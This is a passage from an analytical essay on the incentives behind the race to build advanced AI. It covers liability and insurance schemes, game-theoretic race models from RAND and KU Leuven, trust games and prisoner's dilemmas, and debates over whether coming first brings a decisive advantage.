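If the disaster would kill everyone, the reply is sometimes right. The firm in the example accepts any risk below 33 percent. If an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, then by Jones's formula an executive who would gain only money should accept a risk of at most about 7 percent, even for unlimited wealth. That executive would refuse a 10 percent risk that looks profitable for the firm. But by Bostrom's figures, an average person who expects superintelligence to let them live another 1,400 years should accept a risk of up to about 97 percent, or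 about 44 percent if they discount the future at 3 percent a year. An executive who expects this may accept more risk than the firm would.

A cautious executive will delay a launch only if they also have the power to decide and believe that the danger is real. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand may launch no matter how much they value their life.

A chief executive's caution will achieve little if the board can appoint someone bolder. Suppose an executive could remove a 10 percent risk of their own death by refusing to launch. If they expect to live 40 more years and value each year at 250,000 dollars, those years are worth 10 million dollars to them, and removing the risk is worth 1 million. But if the board would appoint a successor who launched a little later, at a risk of 9.5 percent, refusing would be worth only 50,000 dollars. Rich executives may value their lives more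 highly, but refusing would still be worth only a twentieth of what it would be if nobody could replace them.

A founder who controls most of a company's votes is harder to replace, but may still depend on staff and investors. OpenAI's board had formal control in 2023, but when it tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 employees threatened to leave.

Competition can also lead firms to race when they have everything to lose. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies in a setting where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys everything they all have at stake. Three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The pace that would be best for the three together takes 69 months, with a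 risk of about 4 percent. Without the contest to be first, the fear of losing everything would slow the companies enough to close more than 90 percent of the gap in risk, even if each still ignored the danger its speed creates for the others. Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce the assumed 18-month race, so the model shows how such a race could happen but is not evidence that it will.

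### Liability, insurance and punitive damages

A government can give selfish firms a reason to hold back by making them pay for the harm they cause. Courts and the state must enforce this, but each firm still acts for its own profit. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after firms faced a possible extension of product liability. This suggests that fear of lawsuits can slow a technology, though it may slow useful products as well as dangerous ones.

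The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current American law is too weak, because victims must prove negligence and courts can award only limited punitive damages. Weil would apply strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. This matters for the decision to launch, because under a negligence rule a firm that takes the required precautions pays nothing if disaster strikes anyway. But Shavell found that the negligence rule gives firms with few assets a stronger incentive to take proper care, because doing so frees them from liability altogether.

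It is also unclear who would have to pay when an AI system causes harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that senior figures in and around the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new AI rules. But few precedents settle whether the developer or the user is responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that victims may struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice.

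Even perfect liability law cannot make a firm pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance avoids this problem by charging the firm in advance. A fair premium equals the expected harm, so a 10 percent risk of 10 trillion dollars of harm would require a premium of 1 trillion. The firm's expected worth would then fall to 0.45 trillion, exactly as if it bore the whole harm, and it would not launch. At a 2 percent risk, the premium would be 200 billion, and the firm would gain by launching. The insurance has to be compulsory because a selfish firm would not choose to pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others.

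Insurance works well only if insurers can see how careful the firm is. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that if they cannot, a fully insured firm has less reason to take care than one that stands to lose its own assets. Shavell also considers requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this may shut out firms that could have paid for the expected harm, though not for the worst case.

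The largest harms are also too big for the insurance market. By Trout's figures, American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about 1.1 trillion dollars, a ninth of the harm in the example. Insurers may not want to cover AI at all, and *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes them as pulling back. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that AI companies own an insurer together, so that each has money at stake in the others' safety. Trout favours a similar insurer and, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), takes nuclear power as a precedent. Under Trout's proposal, developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a fixed limit, well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to insure against them.

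Punitive damages could make firms pay for a catastrophe before it happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages to smaller accidents that came close to such a disaster or revealed the same danger. Suppose a firm worth 1 trillion dollars has a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a small accident and a 0.1 percent chance of doing 10 trillion dollars of harm. The expected catastrophic harm is 10 billion dollars, so punitive damages of 50 billion dollars for the small accident would make the firm's expected damages equal that harm. But if the small accident had only a 1 percent chance, the damages would have to be 1 trillion dollars, the firm's entire worth.

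The approach also fails if no smaller accident comes before the catastrophe. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that firms might prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil would therefore base the damages largely on how closely the two risks are correlated. Trout objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that such damages might be unconstitutional and would give firms only a vague idea of what to fix. Trout would rather have the government insure the largest risks and charge developers according to how dangerous their systems are.

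If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, and no insurer or government could pay. The threat of a later penalty therefore gives a firm no further reason to avoid extinction. A yearly charge would still discourage the risk, because the firm would have to pay it while everyone was alive and could lower it by making the system safer or waiting to launch. The charge could never compensate the victims.

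Someone would still have to estimate the risk to set the charge. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that taxes on harm do not produce the best outcome when developers disagree about the danger and the regulator cannot observe what they believe. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system needs testing, then use the results to approve or withdraw it.

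## When racing is the best reply and when restraint is

An actor without rivals can launch on whatever date suits it best, but if a rival could launch first, the value of waiting depends on what that rival does. In game theory, an actor's best reply is the choice that serves its own interests best, given the rival's choice. Two recent models apply this idea to countries building advanced AI. In both, restraint can be the best reply to a restrained rival, but the models differ on whether it can ever be the best reply to one that is racing.

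### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the American policy research organisation RAND, considers two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will reach AGI first.

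First place is worth A and second place is worth B, which is positive because the second country can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the cautious country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either races, both face an expected harm c, which covers losing control of AGI, misuse of it and war between great powers. For example, if there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would do 240 units of harm, c is 24.

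Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. If both countries hold back, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If only one races, it can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 minus c, and its rival can expect 44 minus c. If both race, their chances are even again and each can expect 60 minus c. In the table, the first payoff in each cell belongs to the country choosing between the rows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
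|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 60, 60 | 44 − c, 76 − c |
| **Country races** | 76 − c, 44 − c | 60 − c, 60 − c |

Leaving aside the cost c, racing gains a country 16 units whatever the rival does, raising its payoff from 60 to 76 if the rival shows restraint and from 44 to 60 if the rival races. In general, this gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). But racing against a restrained rival also makes both countries bear c, which they would otherwise avoid. If the rival is racing, both bear c anyway.

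When c is 10, racing is dominant because it yields 66 instead of 60 against a restrained rival and 50 instead of 34 against a racing one. Both countries therefore race and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 24, racing against a restrained rival yields 52 instead of 60, so a country does better to hold back if its rival does. If its rival races, it still does better to race, for 36 instead of 20, which makes this a trust game. The game changes from one type to the other when c is 16.

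The boundary between racing and restraint depends on how much more first place is worth than second. If second place were worth 80 instead of 20, a country would gain only 4 units by racing, so any loss from racing above 4 units would make restraint stable.

### How sure a country must be of its rival

In a trust game, a country has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. Racing always gains it 16, but it causes the loss of c only if the rival would have held back. If q is the probability of that, restraint is the better choice when q × c is more than 16, or

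q > 16/c.

When c is 24, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. When c is 160, a likelihood above one tenth is enough. A country that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back will race whenever c is below 32, even though mutual restraint is an equilibrium whenever c is above 16.

Two countries that would both gladly hold back can also end up racing because each thinks the other doubts its restraint. Suppose c is 24 and each suspects that the other thinks its rival is only 60 percent likely to hold back. Each then expects the other to race, and so races itself.

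*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, separates two motives for breaking a truce. Greed is what an actor gains by racing while the other holds back, and fear is what it loses by holding back while the other races. In the example, greed is 16 − c and fear is 16. A worse catastrophe raises c, which can remove the greed, but fear stays at 16.

Inspections could reduce that fear. When c is 24, each country gains 24 by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint, so it should be willing to give up something for a reliable way to check on its rival. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that AI's civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Nuclear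 programmes are easier to check because they need distinctive plants that outsiders can observe.

Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on standards, such as special hardware, that make military systems easy to recognise. This might calm fears about weapons, but to decide whether to race, a government needs to know how fast its rival's laboratories are moving, and it could not learn that from the standards alone.

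Countries can also change pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues let them choose again in every round until AGI arrives. One strategy, which game theorists call a grim trigger, is to hold back until the rival races and then race in every later round. A country that breaks this truce gets the extra 16 only if AGI arrives in that same round. After that, both countries race and the cost c is certain. If ordinary AI earns the same returns at either pace in the meantime, the truce holds as long as c is more than 16 times the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. When c is 10, a one-time choice is a prisoner's dilemma, but with repeated choices restraint can last if that chance is below 62.5 percent. The truce is harder to keep if racing also brings quicker profits from ordinary AI, and the threat doesn't work if cheating goes unnoticed. Repetition can also make the rivalry worse, as *Equilibrium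 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds in a game that starts with both countries sabotaging each other.

### The KU Leuven model

The model by Roussel and colleagues also has two states, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing, so a C of 2 means that the drop from losing to catastrophe is twice as large as the drop from winning to losing. In that case, a state that thinks losing is as bad as catastrophe has a C of zero.

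A state that pauses has a safety level, s, of 1 and causes no catastrophe if it wins. A state that races has an s of 0.85, so its victory carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of such an outcome. Racing also makes a state faster, and σ (sigma) determines how much that speed affects who wins. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. In the formulas it works like luck, because a high σ gives the slower state a better chance.

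Take two equal states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win. If one races alone, it wins 82 percent of the time. Its chance of a safe win rises by 19.5 points to 69.5 percent, but it creates a 12.26 percent chance of catastrophe. When C is above about 1.6 (19.5 divided by 12.26), that state does better by pausing too.

Restraint achieves much less if the rival is racing. A state that pauses lowers its own chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 18.2 percent, and the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12.26 percent. Pausing is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9, the ratio of those two drops (24.3 and 2.74 percentage points).

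In general, let b = (1 − s)/σ, and let r be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state should pause against a pausing rival if

C > W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−b)) × r − 1,

and against a racing rival if

C > sW/(1 − s) × (exp(b) − 1) × r − 1.

For equal states, r is one half, and the thresholds are as follows.

| | Pause against a pausing rival | Pause against a racing rival |
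|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds because the loser still gets 0.3. Doubling σ also lowers them because speed then adds less to the chance of winning. A lone racer beats an equal rival 68 percent of the time instead of 82 percent, and a state that pauses against a racer keeps a 32 percent chance of winning safely.

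One weakness of the model is that s sets both the danger of racing and the speed it brings. If racing carried a 5 percent risk instead of 15, it would also give a smaller lead, and the thresholds in the first row would become 2.9 and 5.2. A real government might gain a lot of speed for little extra danger, or the reverse, and the formulas cannot represent either case.

Between the two thresholds, equal states are in a trust game, as in the RAND model, and each should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. When C is 2, it must put the probability of its rival pausing above 79 percent, but when C is 5, 20 percent is enough.

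When one state is ahead, Roussel and colleagues also find that the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races, a case they call Subversion. The table compares equal rivals with a pair in which the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, again with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| Name in the model | Stable outcome | Equal rivals | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|---|
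| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Racing while the frontrunner pauses would raise this laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, so the laggard holds back only if C is at least 3.6. Below that figure it races whatever the frontrunner does, so promises from the frontrunner don't help. When C is below 1.4, the frontrunner races too, but only because it knows the laggard will. The frontrunner then has good reason to offer the laggard a share of the benefits, since this would reduce W and so lower the value of C at which the laggard would stop.

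### Why the models disagree about a racing rival

In the RAND model, one racing country makes the whole cost c certain, even if its cautious rival comes first. Holding back against a racing rival therefore prevents no harm and only lowers a country's chance of coming first. Grace's simple games rest on the same assumption, that a second builder adds no danger. In the Leuven model, only the winner's caution affects the risk of catastrophe, so a state that pauses and still wins prevents any catastrophe. A state that pauses while an equally matched rival races still wins 18 percent of the time.

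Which assumption is better depends on where the danger comes from. If the main danger is that the first superintelligence escapes control, and a safe one could stop any later system from doing so, then the risk depends on the winner's caution. If the race itself is dangerous, because it could provoke a war or because stolen systems could spread, a single racer may be enough to cause much of the harm. The loser may also go on building a dangerous system after the race. Roussel and colleagues leave this out but acknowledge that it could change both the risk and the best choice.

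Abraham and colleagues likewise acknowledge that two racers may be more dangerous than one. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, as above, if a second racer added more than 16 to the cost c, restraint would become the best reply to a racing rival. If c is 24 with one racer and 44 with two, each country should hold back whatever the other does.

The result also depends heavily on what "pausing" means. In the Leuven formulas, it means extreme caution, so if two states pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, in perfect safety. If pausing meant building nothing, a lone racer would be certain to win. With W at 1, a state that stopped while its rival raced would get −0.15C, and one that joined the race would get 0.425 − 0.15C. Racing would then be the better reply to a racing rival however bad a catastrophe was, just as in the RAND model. Mutual restraint could still be stable if C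 were above about 2.3, assuming that the world without superintelligence is worth 0.5, halfway between winning and losing. The threshold of 8.9 thus applies to states that keep building but slow down for safety, and is not a reason for a state to stop alone.

It also matters who suffers the disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which two developers are either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers earn 59 each. An unsafe developer earns nothing if it has a disaster; otherwise it earns 121.6 against a safe one and 68 against another unsafe one. A safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 5.4 whether or not the unsafe one has a disaster. If the chance of disaster is below 51.5 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Above 92.1 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between those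 values, both outcomes are equilibria.

The upper boundary exists because the safe developer keeps its 5.4 even when its rival suffers a disaster. If the disaster destroyed both developers, being unsafe would be the better reply to an unsafe rival at any risk below 100%, because the same chance of survival would multiply both the 68 and the 5.4. An actor can therefore have less reason to hold back against a racer when the danger threatens everyone than when it threatens only those who race.

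### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Many writers on AI assume that racing is the dominant strategy. In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, responds to two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind might never catch up, so any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AI, because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence already means using it. A country that kept its promise not to build one could not strike back at a country that secretly broke the same promise. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

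Papenhausen replies that a country has no need to strike back if breaking the promise is already a bad bet for its rival. In Papenhausen's model nothing changes if neither side builds. A side that builds alone either wins or causes a catastrophe, so building alone pays only if

chance of catastrophe < value of winning / (value of winning + cost of catastrophe).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the boundary is 50 percent, which is roughly Ash's figure. The boundary falls to 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing doesn't affect the boundary, because nobody loses when both sides hold back.

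Katzke and Futerman (2024) also conclude that the race is a trust game. They start from two beliefs meant to justify racing: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. If both are true, they argue, a race greatly raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology, both of which states concerned with survival should want to avoid.

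Other models produce a prisoner's dilemma by changing what states are assumed to value. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by how hostile the two are. Slowing down then makes a state less secure whatever the rival does. This measure leaves out catastrophe, so racing is dominant by assumption. The paper ranks capability above safety on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a later one. A government with a very high discount rate might think this way, but one that expected to lose control within a few years would not.

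Papenhausen is therefore right that competition alone does not make the race a prisoner's dilemma. It also depends on how much the rivals value winning and how much they fear catastrophe. Papenhausen's claim that doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, offered as a conservative estimate, is harder to defend on selfish grounds. It rests on the loss of all human control over the future, but a selfish person cares about only a small part of that future. For Bostrom's average person, who expects superintelligence to bring another 1,400 years, the boundary is the break-even risk of about 97 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that person would lose the equivalent of about 18 years in a catastrophe and gain about 14 by winning, so the boundary falls to about 44 percent. A race between leaders who thought like this could be a prisoner's dilemma even at risks that would appal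 most people.

Even in a trust game, the rivals may end up racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a good objection in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust game an agreement can succeed without changing any payoff if it changes what each side expects of the other. Papenhausen accepts that verification and reassurance are the hard part.

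Papenhausen's own payoffs show how hard mutual restraint could be to achieve. Suppose losing is as bad as winning is good, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing. At an 11 percent risk of catastrophe, the game is only just a trust game, and a side should hold back only if it is at least 90 percent sure that its rival will. At a 20 percent risk, it needs to be only 44 percent sure. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe, it would need to be 80 percent sure at that same 20 percent risk. The fear of defeat that Aschenbrenner and Ash describe thus can't turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make mutual restraint very difficult to achieve.

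A side's confidence may also have little to do with the facts. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what AGI can actually do. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to a decisive breakthrough could attack to prevent it.

### Whether governments fear a catastrophe more than before

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, so states may be closer to a stable pause than most people assume. They first cite a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a six-month pause. More than 30,000 people signed it. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023 polls, 43 percent of YouGov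 respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, and 61 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity. In a Future of Life Institute poll published in October 2025, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

These polls show that worry is common, but they cannot show that it has grown, because their questions differed. The more recent polls that Papenhausen cites cannot show this either. In October 2025, 53 percent of respondents told Yahoo News and YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. This is hard to compare with the 43 percent of 2023, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. More importantly, C is a ratio. To estimate it, pollsters would have to ask how much worse a catastrophe would be than coming second to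 China, and none of them did. Polls of Americans are also no evidence of how leaders in Beijing see the matter, and only weak evidence of how leaders in Washington do.

The evidence from governments is more relevant, since they would make the choice. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order that required AI developers to share safety test results. The next month, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries signed a declaration that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. By the Seoul summit of May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to link their AI safety institutes.

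But none of these steps required a country to slow down, so a government could take them all and still value winning above caution. The list also stops in May 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. The Leuven researchers concede in *The Selfish Moratorium*, their essay for KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

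A reader of that essay objected that only the United States is racing, while China mainly wants to spread cheap models through its industry. If so, the United States faces a restrained rival, and the relevant threshold for equal states is 1.6 instead of 8.9. But American leaders would have to believe this and trust that China would not speed up once they slowed down.

The argument from rising fear also holds everything else constant, as Roussel and colleagues make clear. Yet the events that make governments afraid of superintelligence may also convince them that it is possible and worth having. Aschenbrenner makes this point against treaties, arguing that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake. In the Leuven model, greater confidence that superintelligence can be built means a lower σ. Suppose that C rises from 1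 to 1.5 while σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Two equal states with W at 1 would start in a trust game, because C is above the threshold of 0.76. They would end in a prisoner's dilemma, because C is then below the new threshold of 1.6, even though both states had come to fear a catastrophe more.

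## How much coming first is worth

The size of the winner's advantage is an input to both the RAND model and the model by Roussel and colleagues. In practice, it depends on what a frontrunner could do with its lead before the others caught up.

### The case for a decisive advantage

People who expect a very large advantage usually assume that AI will take over AI research. Suppose each generation of AI halves the time needed to build the next, so that the first takes a year, the second six months and the third three months. A laggard that starts six months late reaches the first generation in month 18, just as the frontrunner reaches the second. Four and a half months later, the frontrunner has the fourth generation and the laggard still has the first. If every generation took a year, the laggard would never be more than one generation behind.

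*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how a state could use the feedback loop from automated AI R&D to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. The most extreme result would be a "decisive strategic advantage", which Patell and Guest discuss in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). It would let a country get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely, but they think it is far from clear that this is possible.

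Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" and complete dominance over countries without it. A lead would also help with safety, because the United States could "cash in" part of it to spend longer making its systems controllable. The United States could then use its stronger position to set the terms of an international safety regime. If this is right, a selfish government should accept considerable danger to avoid coming second.

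In 2026 the view persists mostly in slogans. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and an August essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals.

A race can also be more dangerous when winning is worth more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states competing to deploy a risky military technology. In the model, the danger is usually greater when a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory more.

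### Whether a decisive advantage makes racing self-defeating

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the argument that coming first could give a decisive advantage, and use it to argue against racing. Dominance would require progress too fast for rivals to match and a way to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. They warn that racing could end democracy in the winning country, as well as lead to war or loss of control.

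The argument about war is that a government about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the other side's data centres and chip factories before the other side finished building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the attack might not happen. The threatened government might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing either. The project might stay secret, but its buildings and power consumption would probably reveal it. Or the threatened government might not attack because it expected to win the race, but that requires a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

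This explains well why a rival might want to attack, but it doesn't show that the rival would. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. Katzke and Futerman also don't consider a rival that is unaware now but may become aware later. Such a rival could give a frontrunner a reason to hurry.

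As for loss of control, a system that could defeat any army could also defeat its makers, and very fast progress would leave them little time to learn how to control it. These points are plausible, but they don't show that a state should hold back. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which building is the better choice. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so it builds. The choice reverses if building also brings a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, which raises the total risk to 23.5 percent, or if an agreement cuts the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent.

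The argument about democracy is that whoever controls a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, could overpower the rest of the country as easily as they could defeat a foreign army. Citizens and legislators would then lose out even if their country won the race. But the few people in charge might gain enormously, and a one-party state might welcome more central control, so some of those deciding whether to race may see this concentration of power as a reason to do it.

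In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative trust game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above one in nine, which is why they believe inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But these payoffs make being left behind only slightly worse than mutual racing, although Katzke and Futerman assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If being left behind were instead worth −20, and mutual racing −10 because each side might lose, a state would need to be about 56 percent sure that its rival would hold back.

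### What shrinks the advantage

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) doubts that the winner would get a decisive advantage. If AI progress is divided into numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would therefore need a large lead, and the countries behind it have several ways to prevent that.

A laggard can catch up by copying, for example by training its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. It also gains more than the frontrunner from extra computing power and data, because these bring diminishing returns at the frontier. Theft is faster still. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five reliably stops the most determined attacks by powerful states. In the example above, a laggard that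 stole the frontrunner's fourth-generation model would make up three generations at once, provided it had the computers and staff to use it.

A frontrunner also needs time to put its inventions to use. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that even superhuman systems may have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

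In the example, the laggard reaches each generation of AI exactly six months after the frontrunner, however far behind it looks in between. The lead lasts six months unless the frontrunner stops the laggard. If new weapons take two years to build, the laggard will have the same AI long before the frontrunner can use those weapons.

Nuclear weapons make dominance even harder. Patell and Guest note that the frontrunner would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. If a rival launched 300 warheads and a new missile defence had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, three would still get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be only about 5 percent. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States is unwilling to risk even one major city in a war with China.

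An intelligence explosion might be fast enough to overcome all these obstacles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such an explosion would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that loses control of its AI has no advantage. This lowers the value of racing, but a government that expected a 30 percent chance of losing control might still be attracted by a 70 percent chance of dominance.

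### Whether racing makes the rival race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In the original game, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because it is doubtful that the racer would gain a decisive advantage. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation would bring further benefits, such as joint safety research. The result is a trust game in which a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in three.

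Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. But the order depends heavily on the last revision. Without it, a country gets 3 against a restrained rival whether or not it races, and does better by racing if its rival races, so racing never leaves it worse off than restraint. Much of the argument therefore depends on the benefits of cooperation. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the dangers only when both sides race. If a lone racer also endangers everyone, including itself, racing alone should be worth less than 3, and restraint would look better even without those benefits.

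Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a country can provoke its rival by racing, because the rival may conclude that it must race too. This can favour restraint even with the original payoffs. Suppose the rival would be 80 percent likely to hold back if the country held back, but only 10 percent likely if the country raced. Restraint would then yield 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, and racing 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2. If the first probability were 70 percent, restraint would yield only 2.1 and racing would be better. Restraint is therefore better only if the rival can see what the country does and is quite likely to follow its example. They take no position on how to treat a rival that is certain to race either way.

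They do not think China was such a rival in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. Rendall and colleagues wrote similarly in October 2026 that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as though it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They added that the United States had not consistently raced either, because it had allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Public conduct is weak evidence about secret programmes, but a project as large as Katzke and Futerman imagine would be hard to hide.

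### Sabotage by a threatened rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could deter one another from racing. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that came close to superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project by covert sabotage, open cyberattack or, as a last resort, bombing data centres. If rivals would disable half of all leading projects before they gave their states any advantage, the expected advantage of leading the race would be halved.

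Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence could delay development but not stop it permanently. As algorithms and chips improve, a project will eventually no longer need the giant data centres that make good targets. Better security may also defeat quiet sabotage, leaving missiles as the only threat. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. Deterrence also fails if one side does not realise the other is prepared to attack. They leave open whether deterrence would be more or less likely than a race to end in nuclear war.

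Doubt that states would attack a nuclear power over AI research weakens Katzke and Futerman's warning that racing leads to war, but it also weakens the threat that is supposed to deter states from racing.

### Sharing the prize in return for restraint

Rivals could also deliberately shrink the winner's advantage. Suppose the two countries in the RAND example agree that the winner will give the loser 20 units, so that first place is worth 80 instead of 100 and second place 40 instead of 20. If both hold back, each can still expect 60 on average, but racing gains a country only 8 units instead of 16. However, the winner would have no selfish reason to pay once it had won, just as Hume's farmer had no reason to help once his own corn was in.

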